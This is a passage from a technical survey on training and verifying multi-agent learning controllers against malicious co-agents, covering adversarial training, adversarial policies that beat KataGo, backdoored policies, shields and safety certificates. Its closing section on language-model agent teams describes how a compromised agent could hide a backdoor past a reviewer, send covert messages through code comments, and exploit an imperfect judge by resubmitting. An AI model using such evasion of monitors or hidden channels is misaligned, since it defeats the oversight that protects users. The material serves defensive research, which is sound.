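HypRL reached the goals in far fewer steps on three of the four maps. On Pentagon it needed 11.9 steps instead of 75.2, but averaged 0.53 collisions instead of none. It collided more often than even plain CQ-learning on ISR and Pentagon, though the Pentagon figure has a standard error of 0.5 and is therefore an imprecise estimate of the true rate.

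Both HypRL and the shield had zero collisions for SUNY and MIT, but only the shield blocks collisions by construction. With ten evaluations in each of ten runs, a policy that collides in 3 percent of episodes would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no collisions.

In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, a submarine has to collect treasure quickly. Hsu and colleagues split the task between a collector and a driver who must stay together. They measured how many steps the pair needed to collect treasure worth more than 30:

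| Algorithm | Training episodes | Hand-written reward | HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 500 | 268.0 | 71.6 |
| PPO | 1,000 | 39.8 | 183.5 |
| DQN | 500 | 926.3 | 155.4 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 997.2 | 339.9 |

HypRL was faster than the hand-written reward in every setting except PPO after 1,000 episodes. But with both algorithms, the policy trained with HypRL took more than twice as many steps after 1,000 episodes as after 500. A designer therefore can't assume that longer training on the formula brings the policy closer to satisfying it.

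The wildfire results depend on the choice of baseline. One hand-written reward gave more weight to fires and the other to victims. On the 3-by-3 grid, PPO with the fire-heavy reward never finished the rescue within the limit of 1,000 steps, while PPO with the victim-heavy reward took 787 on average. On the 5-by-5 grid, PPO took 7,058 steps with the fire-heavy reward and did not finish within 10,000 with the victim-heavy one. Hsu and colleagues report that HypRL did better than their baseline, which used the victim-heavy reward on both grids. That was the slower of the two hand-written rewards on the larger grid, so the baseline there was easier to beat.

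HypRL did well on a task whose specification compares two agents. Two robots shared one resource, and the formula required their totals to stay within 10 of each other. By the end of training, each robot obtained 40 to 45 units per episode out of a possible 50, with almost no gap between them. None of the four hand-written rewards produced both a high total and a small gap.

### Agents that see only part of the environment

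HypRL's policies can use the state of every agent. *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses global information only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. An agent that produces an ∃ trace therefore cannot see the ∀ trace that its Skolem function takes as input, so another network predicts that trace from the agent's observations. The optimality proof assumes that these predictions are accurate.

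Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested the method on battles in the computer game StarCraft II. On a map called corridor, regarded as one of the hardest, their formula encourages the agents to hold a narrow passage and fight there. The median win rate rose to about 60 percent, while the same learning algorithm with the standard reward stayed below 5 percent. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the logic and how much from the tactical advice, because only the formula included a good tactic. The advice clearly matters, since the win rate fell to almost zero when they removed the part of another formula that encourages agents to shoot.

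They also compared quantifiers in a partially observable wildfire task, where one learning algorithm converged after about 500,000 steps with a ∀∃ formula and 800,000 with a ∀∀ formula. In these methods, changing a quantifier from ∀ to ∃ changes the information that the agent's policy receives, but not the policy's objective.

### Why "for all" means a partner here

The grid-world formula begins with ∀π and then requires the first robot to reach its goal on π. Under the semantics of the earlier sections, the formula is false, because the first robot stands still forever on one of its possible traces. HypRL can satisfy it only because π ranges over the traces of a policy that HypRL trains for the first robot. It trains both robots' policies with the same reward, to make ψ true. "For all π" therefore covers only what a trained partner does, not what an attacker might do instead.

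Let J(s, m) be the expected reward when the controller follows *s* and the co-agent follows *m*. The two objectives differ in one word:

| Co-agent | Objective | Best value in the two-gate game, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| trained partner (HypRL, HyPOLE) | max over *s*, max over *m*, of J(s, m) | 1 |
| malicious | max over *s*, min over *m*, of J(s, m) | 0.875 |

For the last column, J is the probability of passing. With a partner, the controller can learn to always pick right while the co-agent learns to always pick left, so they succeed every time, but the same controller never passes against an attacker. The max-max objective also doesn't favour the safer of two controllers that always succeed with the partner. The policy from the previous section that draws the round of its first right pick at random always succeeds with this partner too, and it passes any attacker with probability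 at least 6/7. If the learner receives a reward after every step, as in HypRL, training will favour "always right" because that policy passes sooner.

HyPOLE has an additional weakness here because its prediction network learns from the behaviour of trained partners. A malicious co-agent can make the predictions wrong simply by behaving differently from those partners.

The designer has to give the co-agent's policy the opposite reward and also remove the co-agent's duties from ψ, leaving only the controller's. If those duties stayed in the grid-world formula, a malicious first robot could make the robustness value very low by staying away from its own goal, and nothing the second robot did would help.

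The guarantee also depends on the learning algorithm. After training, DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, so its policy is deterministic. In the two-gate game, it therefore guarantees a probability of 0, whichever objective the designer chose. PPO can learn to choose a gate at random, with equal probability.

### Alternating between attacker and controller

Adversarial training is the usual way to approach the max-min objective. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) writes its two halves as

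attacker: min over *m* of U(s, m)

controller: max over *s* of U(s, m)

where U is the controller's expected reward. A training program freezes the controller and trains an attacker on the negative of the controller's reward. It then freezes the attacker, trains the controller against it, and repeats. Each half is ordinary reinforcement learning for one side, because the frozen policy becomes part of the environment. The method also works for other threats. *SAJA* (2025) describes a version in which the attacker isn't a co-agent at all, but a network that slightly alters what the controller's team observes.

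This procedure can cycle. Suppose the controller in the two-gate game starts with "always left". The best attacker against it also always picks left. The controller then switches to "always right", the attacker does the same, and the controller returns to "always left". Each new controller beats the attacker it trained against but loses to the next one. The procedure never reaches the policy of choosing a gate by a fair coin flip, which would guarantee 0.875.

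Smaller updates don't solve this. Consider a single round in which the controller picks left with probability *p* and the attacker with probability *q*. The controller passes with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. A small increase in *p* changes this at the rate 1 − 2q, and a small increase in *q* changes it at the rate 1 − 2p. If both agents update at the same moment with step size 0.1, the rules are

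p → p + 0.1(1 − 2q)

q → q − 0.1(1 − 2p)

The pair (*p*, *q*) then circles the solution (½, ½), moving about 2 percent further away with each update. If the agents take turns, so that the attacker responds to the controller's new *p*, the pair keeps circling at roughly the same distance without reaching the fair coin. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025) reports similar behavior in attackers and defenders trained in a simulated network. Simultaneous learning was unstable because each agent's opponent kept changing. Alternating updates or training against a population of opponents reduced the instability.

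A population helps because it keeps old attackers in the training process. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that if both players in a finite two-player zero-sum game keep choosing a best response to the average of the other's past choices, the averages converge to optimal strategies. Because the result covers only the averages, a designer who relies on it has to deploy a random draw from all the controllers found during training. The last controller may be as easy to beat as "always left". The theorem also assumes exact best responses, which neural networks don't provide. Some guarantees exist for richer games. *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) cites convergence results by Kalogiannis and colleagues for a team facing an adversary. It also cites work by Li and colleagues that treats "malicious" as a hidden type,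 so the honest agents have to learn during the run whom to distrust.

### Does the training scheme matter?

*Learning to Contest* (2026) compared training schemes in a group of six agents, some of which may defect and free-ride on the others' cooperation. After training, a new defector learned a best response to the finished policies, and the experimenters recorded a free-riding score, where lower is better. Scores were about 1.2 to 1.5 after training against one defector that learned alongside the cooperators, a population of four such defectors, or a league of opponents. Training against a fixed adversary gave 1.8 to 2.2.

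In that environment, it mattered that the adversary could learn, and the number of adversaries made no visible difference. With five random seeds per scheme, small differences could have gone unnoticed. In the two-gate game, a single learning opponent isn't enough, so the result may not carry over to tasks where the controller has to be unpredictable.

The experimenters also trained with up to four defectors out of six agents. A lone defector remained the worst case, with scores of 1.13 to 1.60, and with two or more the score fell towards 1. *Learning to Contest* attributes this to there being less cooperation left to exploit when more agents defect. That explanation applies to agents that seek profit, so it concerns what Abraham and colleagues call resilience, not immunity. A malicious coalition that only wants the others to fail doesn't need cooperation to exploit, and it loses nothing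 by growing, since extra members can always behave honestly. The defectors also shared one policy, which rules out plans that need different roles, such as parking at two different gates.

### Attackers that are too strong to learn from

Adversarial training fails when the attacker can make success impossible. In the parking game with two co-agents, the attacker soon learns to cover both gates. From then on, the controller receives the same reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing, not even to take a free gate.

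*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) observed something similar in a cooperative game. An adversary that simply minimised the score chose partners that stood still in a corner. An adversary that maximised regret instead found a wider range of behaviour, and the agents trained against it did better. In terms of J, this objective is

max over *s*, min over *m*, of [J(s, m) − max over *s*′ of J(s′, m)]

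This is the low-regret requirement with expected rewards in place of steps. The controller has no regret if the attacker covers both gates, so to cause regret the attacker has to leave a gate open and make the controller miss it.

*ROTATE* (2025), which trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, adds a bonus, weighted by λ, for teammates that do well with their ideal partner. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and λ is 3, a teammate that maximises the combined objective reaches at least 0.75 with its ideal partner. This keeps teammates that no partner could do well with out of the training, but it is an assumption about the co-agents that a malicious coalition need not satisfy. A bound of 0.75 would exclude an attacker that limits the best controller to a 50% chance of success, although a good controller still does better against that attacker than a bad one.

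*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* objects to plain adversarial training for a different reason. In a cooperative game, an attacker has to harm itself to harm its partner, which a rational agent wouldn't do. The paper calls this self-sabotage. The objection is reasonable if the co-agents want to succeed themselves, but it doesn't apply to a malicious agent that wants the controller to fail, or to a faulty machine, which has no aim. A designer who excludes self-sabotage should therefore add that restriction on *m* to the specification.

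### Attackers that the learner doesn't find

The "min over *m*" in the objective covers all attackers, but training tests the controller only against those the learning algorithm finds. Suppose the strongest attacker found in training reduces the controller's probability of success to 0.8. The worst-case probability is then at most 0.8, and it may be 0.

This can happen in the two-gate game if the controller uses a pseudo-random generator instead of real coins. A learned attacker that sees only the picks will probably find no pattern, so the controller will pass about 87.5 percent of the time and training will appear to have succeeded. But an attacker who knew the seed would stop the controller every time.

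A defence may also depend on knowing the attacker in advance. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested existing countermeasures against attacks that can involve several agents. PATROL, a game-theoretic defence, worked in a zero-sum game with one victim and one attacker, but only if the defender already knew the attacking agent. Its theory assumes exactly two agents with opposite interests, so it doesn't extend to a system where the number of attackers varies.

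## Checking a policy that has already been trained

A policy that beats every attacker it met in training may still lose to one it never met. To rule this out, a designer has to check the finished policy against all co-agent strategies:

∀m. Pr(F goal) ≥ c

Checking a trained policy is easier than synthesizing one, because the controller's strategy is already fixed. If the game is small and the designer knows its rules, an algorithm can find the worst co-agent exactly.

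### Computing the best response

Against a fixed policy, the malicious coalition faces a Markov decision process, which dynamic programming solves by working backwards from the last round. For example, the policy that always passes the honest co-agent in the three-round two-gate game picks right with probability 4/7 in round one. If it has picked only left so far, it picks right with probability 2/3 in round two and with certainty in round three. Once it has picked right, it picks either gate with probability 1/2 in every later round.

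The co-agent can find itself in five different situations. The value of a situation is the lowest probability of passing that the co-agent can still force on the controller:

| Situation | Co-agent picks left | Co-agent picks right | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3, controller has picked right before | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Round 3, only left so far | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 2, controller has picked right before | 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 | 3/4 |
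| Round 2, only left so far | 2/3 + 1/3 · 0 | 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Round 1 | 4/7 + 3/7 · 2/3 | 3/7 + 4/7 · 3/4 | 6/7 |

Each entry is the probability of passing in this round, plus the probability that the game goes on times the value of the next situation. The last row confirms the guarantee of 6/7. To check bounded degradation, the algorithm runs again with the honest co-agent's picks filled in. This second run gives 1, so the degradation is 1/7.

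For a policy of the same kind with 20 rounds, the table has 39 rows, although the co-agent can make about a million sequences of picks.

### What goes wrong with a neural policy

This calculation usually fails on trained policies for several reasons. A common remedy is to assume that the adversary sees everything, but this gives a safe bound for only some of these problems.

The first problem is that the system's dynamics may be unknown. Checking a policy against an adversary that sees the full state proves nothing about the real system if the model is wrong, so the designer must also let the adversary choose the transition probabilities, within ranges that contain the true ones. This takes surprisingly little extra computation. According to Berthon and colleagues, checking a reachability goal against all strategies and all such errors takes polynomial time if every probability may be off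 by a fixed amount. If the errors depend on a fixed number of shared unknowns, the problem is in NP ∩ co-NP, a class between P and NP.

Continuous states are similar. A table can't have a row for every position of a robot, so the designer groups positions into cells. The bound is safe if the adversary may also choose the robot's position within its cell. Testing only the centre of each cell doesn't give a safe bound, because a network that brakes at 2.0 and 2.1 metres from an obstacle could accelerate at 2.05.

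Many networks also have memory, a list of numbers that they carry from one step to the next. The check treats these numbers as part of the state, so it assumes the adversary can read them. This adversary is at least as strong as the real one, so the bound still holds, but it can be useless. For example, the mixed strategy in the two-gate game guarantees nothing against an adversary that can read the chosen gate from memory.

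An all-seeing adversary is also a safe substitute for a coalition whose members see different things. Finding such a coalition's best plan is a decentralised planning problem, which Pontiggia and colleagues prove is undecidable over an infinite horizon even if every agent fully observes its own local state. But the substitute can be much too strong. Suppose one co-agent has a camera that shows which of two gates the controller has chosen at random, and another operates the barrier, but they can't communicate. The controller gets through half the time, while an adversary with both the camera and the barrier would always stop it.

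Retraining is the hardest to handle because any bound holds only for the weights that the designer checked. If the policy keeps learning after deployment, its weights become a kind of memory that attackers can influence through their behaviour. Assuming an all-seeing adversary then gives a safe bound only if the model includes the learning rule and every set of weights that rule could produce. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it, which avoids the problem.

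### Searching for an attack

If dynamic programming is out of reach, a tester can train an attacker against the frozen policy, as in the attacker's half of adversarial training. Gleave and colleagues write the attacker's problem as an MDP with transitions

T_α(s, a) = T(s, a, a_v), where a_v is drawn from the victim's policy

Here *s* is a state, *a* is the attacker's action and a_v is the action of the victim (the controller under attack). The attacker doesn't know the victim's policy, so it doesn't know T_α even if it knows the rules of the game. But it can play against the victim as often as it likes, so it can use reinforcement learning.

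A successful attack refutes the ∀m claim for this policy, because one bad *m* is enough. Another policy might withstand the attack, so ∃s. ∀m may still be true. As in training, a search that finds no attack does not prove the ∀m claim.

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned by playing against old versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker won 47 percent of games. An attacker trained for 20 million steps to play in its place won 86 percent. The attacker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over.

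The attacker had found specific body positions that made the runner's network choose bad actions. Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the losses, since blockers that moved randomly or lay still won less than 1 percent of games. When the experimenters hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of its games against this attacker, but its win rate against the ordinary blocker fell from 53 to 22 percent. The 99 percent win rate does not guarantee that the runner is robust to other attackers, because this attacker had trained against a runner that could see its position.

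Training the runner further against the attacker protected it from that attacker. A new attacker then beat the retrained runner, this time by physically blocking it.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

These robots were not very good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. Go is a better test. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The strongest open-source Go program, KataGo, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its users measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

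Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers that could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

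The experimenters then added a rule that prevented such passes and repeated the attack. The new attacker won all 1,048 games against the defended version of KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7 percent of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Without the extra rule, KataGo lost 72 percent of games even with ten million visits per move.

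The new attack is called cyclic because of the shape it produces. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high until long after it has lost the ring. The attacker otherwise plays very badly and loses to amateurs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training games. The experimenters themselves ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns learning. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. For each defence, they trained new attackers. The table also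 includes a figure from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same project, for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits:

| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
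| Nine rounds | cyclic, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence shows that a failed attack can be misleading. A tester who had only the separately trained attacker would have seen it win 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits and might have concluded that the defence worked. The ninth attacker won 42 percent of games against the same network, even when the network used sixteen times as much search.

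With enough search, each new defender could usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so this failure also differs from the cycling described in the section on training. The defender failed because its defence didn't generalise to the next variation of the same attack, even though the variations look much alike to humans. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding attacks took 18 times as much, which limited how many the defender could learn from.

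The rules of Go do not make such defeats inevitable. Go is a finite game in which players take turns and see the whole board, so one of the two players has a deterministic strategy that never loses. Humans also have little trouble defending against the cyclic attack.

### Newer systems

*VGC-Bench* (2025) is a test environment for competitive Pokémon battles, where both players choose their moves at the same time. Its best agent won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. The experimenters then trained an attacker against the strongest agent in each of four settings, and after three million steps each attacker won about 100 percent of its games. As in the two-gate game, predictability is a weakness because the players move simultaneously. Strong human players also learned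 to beat the agent after enough games in a row.

KataGo has changed since the attacks of 2024, and the win rates from those attacks don't show whether its new networks are more or less vulnerable. Somebody has to attack the new networks to find out. The update log of KataGo's training project lists a very strong new network in April 2026, but its ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so they can miss a weakness to an attacker that plays badly in general. KataGo has also released transformer networks, which AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says misread complicated fights less often. That is an improvement in ordinary play, and the vision transformer's 78 percent loss rate is a reason not to infer robustness from it. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview with the program's creator, mentions circular groups among the things Go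 programs still find difficult.

### How many test runs are enough?

A win rate is itself an estimate. Suppose a controller succeeds against one particular co-agent strategy with unknown probability *p*, and a tester observes the fraction p̂ in *n* independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, bounds the probability of a large error:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

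For an error below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, *n* must be at least ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.01²), or 18,445 runs. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the game. Wang and colleagues' 1,052 games determine the win rate to within about 0.042 with the same confidence, which is more than precise enough to refute the claim that KataGo wins at least half of such games.

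To cover *K* co-agent strategies at once, the tester has to make it unlikely that any of the *K* estimates is wrong. It is enough to divide the permitted 5 percent among them:

n ≥ ln(2K/0.05) / (2ε²)

In the two-gate game with *H* = 10, the co-agent's best response is one of 1,024 sequences of ten picks. Testing them all takes 53,102 runs per sequence, or about 54 million in total.

An error of 0.01 may still be too large, because a fair coin fails with probability 1/1024 in this game, about a tenth of that error. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would take about 184 million runs for a single strategy.

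The number of strategies grows much faster if the co-agent can react. Suppose the game always lasts ten rounds, and the controller has to pass in at least five of them. In round two, the co-agent can respond differently to each of the controller's two possible first picks, in round three to each of four pairs of picks, and so on. It can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations with two choices in each, so it has 2¹⁰²³ strategies, a number with 308 digits. Because *K* is inside a logarithm, testing each strategy takes only about 3.6 million runs, but there are too many strategies to test them all.

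A tester can check a random sample of co-agents instead of all of them. Pontiggia and colleagues mention a statistical method of this kind, which samples policies and traces to check HyperLTL formulas with a time limit. The result describes typical co-agents, so it may not hold for an attacker. Suppose a controller fails after one particular sequence of ten picks. A test of 100 random sequences would have a 91 percent chance of missing it.

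Such triggers can be deliberate. *PolicyGuard* (2026) studies policies with backdoors, including some for You Shall Not Pass in which an opponent's action activates the harmful behaviour. In one version, the attacker leaves the original policy unchanged and packages it with a second one that takes over when the trigger appears. The proposed defence checks for signs of a backdoor at each step as the policy runs. It doesn't need access to the network's internals, but it has to detect the harmful behaviour in time.

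### Bounds on a network's outputs

Proofs can cover infinitely many situations at once. The simplest ones start with a range for each input of a neural network and compute a range that must contain the output.

Suppose a robot's network receives the distance *x* to a co-agent, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and outputs a speed

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

The designer wants to prove that the robot never reverses, meaning that *y* is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5, so *y* lies between −0.5 and 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove this, because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on *x*.

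Splitting the range of *x* at 0.5 helps. For *x* up to 0.5, the second term is 0, so *y* lies between 0 and 0.5. For larger *x*, the first term is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. In both cases *y* is at least 0, so the robot never reverses.

An algorithm can keep splitting the problem into cases until it proves the property or finds a violation, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from units that compute max(0, x). They also verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each.

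The proof covers every co-agent that can only produce inputs in the chosen range, so the designer has to choose the range carefully. Many methods consider small changes to a normal observation, which would not include the sight of a robot lying on the ground in a contorted position. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* found a similar gap in CAMP, a defence against manipulated observations that had no effect on attacks by trained adversarial agents.

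KataGo is also difficult to check. Each move depends on thousands of network evaluations during the search, so a bound on one evaluation doesn't determine the move.

### Certificates for whole runs

A bound on one output concerns a single step. To prove something about entire runs, a designer can look for a function V that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
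- V is at least 1 in every state that counts as failure.
- Whatever the co-agents do, the expected value of V after the next step is at most its current value.

A quantity that meets the third condition is called a supermartingale. If V meets all three conditions, the probability of ever failing is at most the value of V in the initial state. This is because the expected value of V never rises above its initial value, and V reaches at least 1 in every run that fails.

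For the two-gate game with ten rounds and a fair coin, let V be 1/1024 in round one and twice its previous value in each later round, reaching 1/2 in round ten, with V = 1 after failure and V = 0 after passing. In each round, V doubles with probability one half and drops to 0 otherwise, whichever gate the co-agent picks, so its expected value stays the same. Checking the ten rounds therefore proves that the controller fails with probability at most 1/1024, which is a stronger result than the 54 million test runs could give.

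A different condition proves that the controller reaches its goal. If V is never negative and its expected value falls by at least ε in every step before the goal, the controller needs at most V(start)/ε steps on average. In the two-gate game without a limit on rounds, V can be 2 before passing and 0 afterwards. With a fair coin, the expected value after any round that starts before passing is 1, a fall of 1, so the controller needs at most two rounds on average to pass.

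In a system with continuous states, V can be a second neural network. A program trains it on sampled states to meet the conditions, then divides the state space into cells and uses output bounds to check the conditions everywhere. If the check fails in some cell, the program adds states from that cell to the training data and tries again. The method needs a model of the dynamics, and failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the policy is unsafe.

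The number of cells limits such proofs. Dividing each dimension into 100 intervals produces 100 million cells for a system with four dimensions and 10¹⁶ for one with eight. Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoids that observe the position, velocity and contact forces of every joint. In 2019 they judged existing verification methods practical only for simple environments in which the adversary can vary a few quantities.

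A designer can check bounded degradation by combining proof with sampling. The honest co-agent is one known strategy, so 18,445 runs are enough to estimate the controller's probability of success with it to within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence. Only the controller's success under attack needs a certificate. If the estimate is 0.95 and the certificate guarantees at least 0.85 under attack, the degradation is at most 0.11, with the same confidence.

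### Games with neural components

In many systems, the neural network is one part of an otherwise simple game. A robot might use a network to recognise which gate is free and a short program to decide where to drive. A verifier can divide the robot's possible positions into regions where the network always gives the same answer and treat each region as one state of a finite game. If the bounds on the network's output allow more than one answer, the adversary chooses among them. The verifier solves this game by dynamic programming, and the result is a safe bound if the finite game includes everything the real system can do.

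Existing tools can check the finite part. Berthon and colleagues note that the model checker PRISM can verify stochastic games with simultaneous moves, and that an extension handles uncertain probabilities for two players whose strategies need no memory. A coalition that shares all its information can be treated as one player, so a two-player tool can still give a safe bound for several malicious co-agents. Dividing the space into regions is harder because the work grows with the number of dimensions, as it does for certificates.

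### Building a shield

A shield, like the one Hsu and colleagues compared with their training method, replaces unsafe actions before they reach the system, so there is no need to prove anything about the network.

Suppose a robot leaves a side bay and drives along a corridor towards a malicious truck. It is *r* cells from the bay, and the gap to the truck is *g* cells. In each step the robot moves one cell forward, moves one cell back or waits, while the truck can come up to two cells closer. The robot is safe in the bay. Anywhere else, a gap of 0 or less is a collision. A program builds the shield as follows:

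1. Start with the set of all states without a collision.
2. Remove every state in which, for each action of the robot, some move by the truck leads outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until the set stops changing.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly the actions that stay in the set whatever the truck does.

The first pass removes states where the gap is 1 and the bay is two or more cells away, because the truck catches the robot even if the robot retreats. The second removes states where the gap is 2 and the bay is three or more cells away. The final set contains every state where the robot is in the bay or the gap *g* is at least the distance *r* to the bay. Outside the bay, the robot may always retreat, may wait if *g* ≥ *r* + 2, and may drive forward if *g* ≥ *r* + 4. In the bay, it may always wait, and it may leave if *g* ≥ 4.

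These rules prevent collisions whatever action the network outputs, so the guarantee still holds if the network is retrained or contains a backdoor. It depends on the model of the environment being correct, and would no longer hold if, for example, the truck could move three cells per step. The rules also don't ensure that the robot makes progress. If the truck stops three cells from the bay and stays there, the shield never lets the robot leave.

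A shield can enforce safety requirements because it can detect from the current run when an action would make a violation unavoidable. A comparative requirement such as bounded degradation also depends on other runs, which the shield can't observe. The designer can work around this by computing a deadline in advance, as in the earlier reduction to single paths. Meeting a deadline is a safety requirement, so a shield can enforce it if the controller can guarantee it from the initial state.

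Hsu and colleagues point out that existing shields for several learning agents handle only formulas whose quantifiers are all universal. If a formula also requires some other run to exist, a shield can cause a policy to violate it. Suppose a robot travels to one of two depots and hides which one by choosing between two gates at random. A safety shield blocks the left gate on trips to the first depot because the loads for that depot are too wide for the gate. Every remaining action is safe, but an observer who sees the robot take the left gate now knows that it is going to the second depot.

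## Systems of language-model agents

A shield doesn't depend on the internal workings of the network it guards, so it can guard a language model as well as a robot, as long as a program can recognise the dangerous action, such as deleting a file. But language-model agents mostly influence each other through text, and no program can reliably tell good advice from bad. A formula about these agents therefore combines facts from a log with judgements that may be wrong.

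### What each part of the formula becomes

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, define a system of language-model agents by a set of agents, a set of tools and a graph. Each agent has a name, a short description, a list of tools it may use, and a system message, which contains its standing instructions. Tools are ordinary functions, for example for sending an email or running code. The graph determines which agents can message each other directly. The parts of the earlier formulas then translate as follows:

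| Earlier sections | Language-model agents |
|---|---|
| state | all messages so far, plus the contents of files, accounts and databases |
| action | sending a message or calling a tool |
| strategy | a language model with its system message, tools and sampling settings |
| trace | the log of messages and tool calls |
| honest baseline | the same system with its original system messages |
| malicious coalition | the agents whose system messages an attacker has overwritten |

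No algorithm can go through all the states, because even a message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms.

The honest baseline is harder to define than the table suggests. Several earlier formulas use a proposition "honest", which stays true until a co-agent does something that no honest agent would do. A language model usually picks each word at random from several candidates, so an honest one has a small probability of writing almost any sentence, including a wrong formula or a harmful suggestion. "Honest" would then stay true on nearly every trace, whatever the attacker wrote. Aminof and colleagues' method for detecting broken promises from an agent's moves would still work for promises about tool calls, but it would detect very few broken promises in text.

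A designer can instead use the probabilistic form of bounded degradation, with the original system messages as the honest baseline. A tester can estimate the baseline's probability of success by running the system, but the estimate is out of date as soon as the provider changes the model.

### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

Suppose a planner turns a user's request into tasks, a coder writes the program and a reviewer checks it. An attacker has overwritten the system message of one of them, and the other two don't know which. A deployment tool publishes the code only if the planner and the reviewer have both approved the current version, and any edit cancels earlier approvals. One requirement is

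G(deploy → ok_planner ∧ ok_reviewer)

The log records all three propositions, and the tool itself enforces the formula. A model checker can check the tool's rules by ignoring the text and letting every agent make any permitted call. The model needs only five states, one for each combination of approvals and one for "deployed". The result holds for every language model and every system message. Since the attacker has overwritten only one system message, at least one approval always comes from an agent with its original instructions.

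The designer really wants G(deploy → harmless), but no log records whether code is harmless. An honest reviewer might miss a backdoor, or the coder might use comments to persuade it that the backdoor is a debugging feature. Tests can determine part of whether code is harmless, and the designer needs a person or another language model to judge the rest.

| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
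| Only the coder edits files | permissions |
| No deployment without both approvals | tool log |
| The coder never messages the planner directly | communication graph |
| The program passes a fixed set of tests | test run |
| The plan matches the user's request | judge |
| The reviewer's advice isn't misleading | judge |
| The code is harmless | judge, with help from tests |

Even the communication graph can make a system look more secure than it is. If the planner reads the coder's files, the coder can send it messages in code comments, although the graph shows no connection between them.

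A judge with a low error rate may still offer little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the judge accepts 2 percent of harmful versions and its errors are independent, a coder that submits 50 harmful versions gets at least one accepted with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. Limiting the coder to three submissions reduces this to 6 percent, and a program can enforce that limit exactly. But these figures hold only if the 2 percent rate applies to the versions an attacker would submit, and an attacker who knows which kinds of harmful code the judge tends to miss will choose versions that it accepts more often.

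### Designing against an attacker who sees the design

MaMa searches for designs that remain safe when an attacker takes over some of the agents. Nöther and colleagues model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. Here the designer commits to a system *a*. The attacker then picks up to ε agents and overwrites them, which produces an attacked system *a*′. The attacker can't change the tools or the graph. The intended guarantee has the form

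∃a. ∀a′ with dist(a, a′) ≤ ε. the episodes of a′ are safe

where dist counts the overwritten agents. As in the one-for-all coalition formula, a single design has to handle every choice of agents.

The designer also wants good results without an attack, so the objective is

max over *a* of E[q(episode of a) + η · s(episode of a′)]

where *a*′ is the most harmful attack on *a*, *q* measures the quality of the output, *s* measures safety, and η sets the weight of safety. This is not bounded degradation, because the objective ignores the quality of the work under attack. A system that stops working whenever somebody attacks it can get the best possible score for safety. Nöther and colleagues report that the improved designs also produced better output under attack than the initial ones, though not as good as without an attack.

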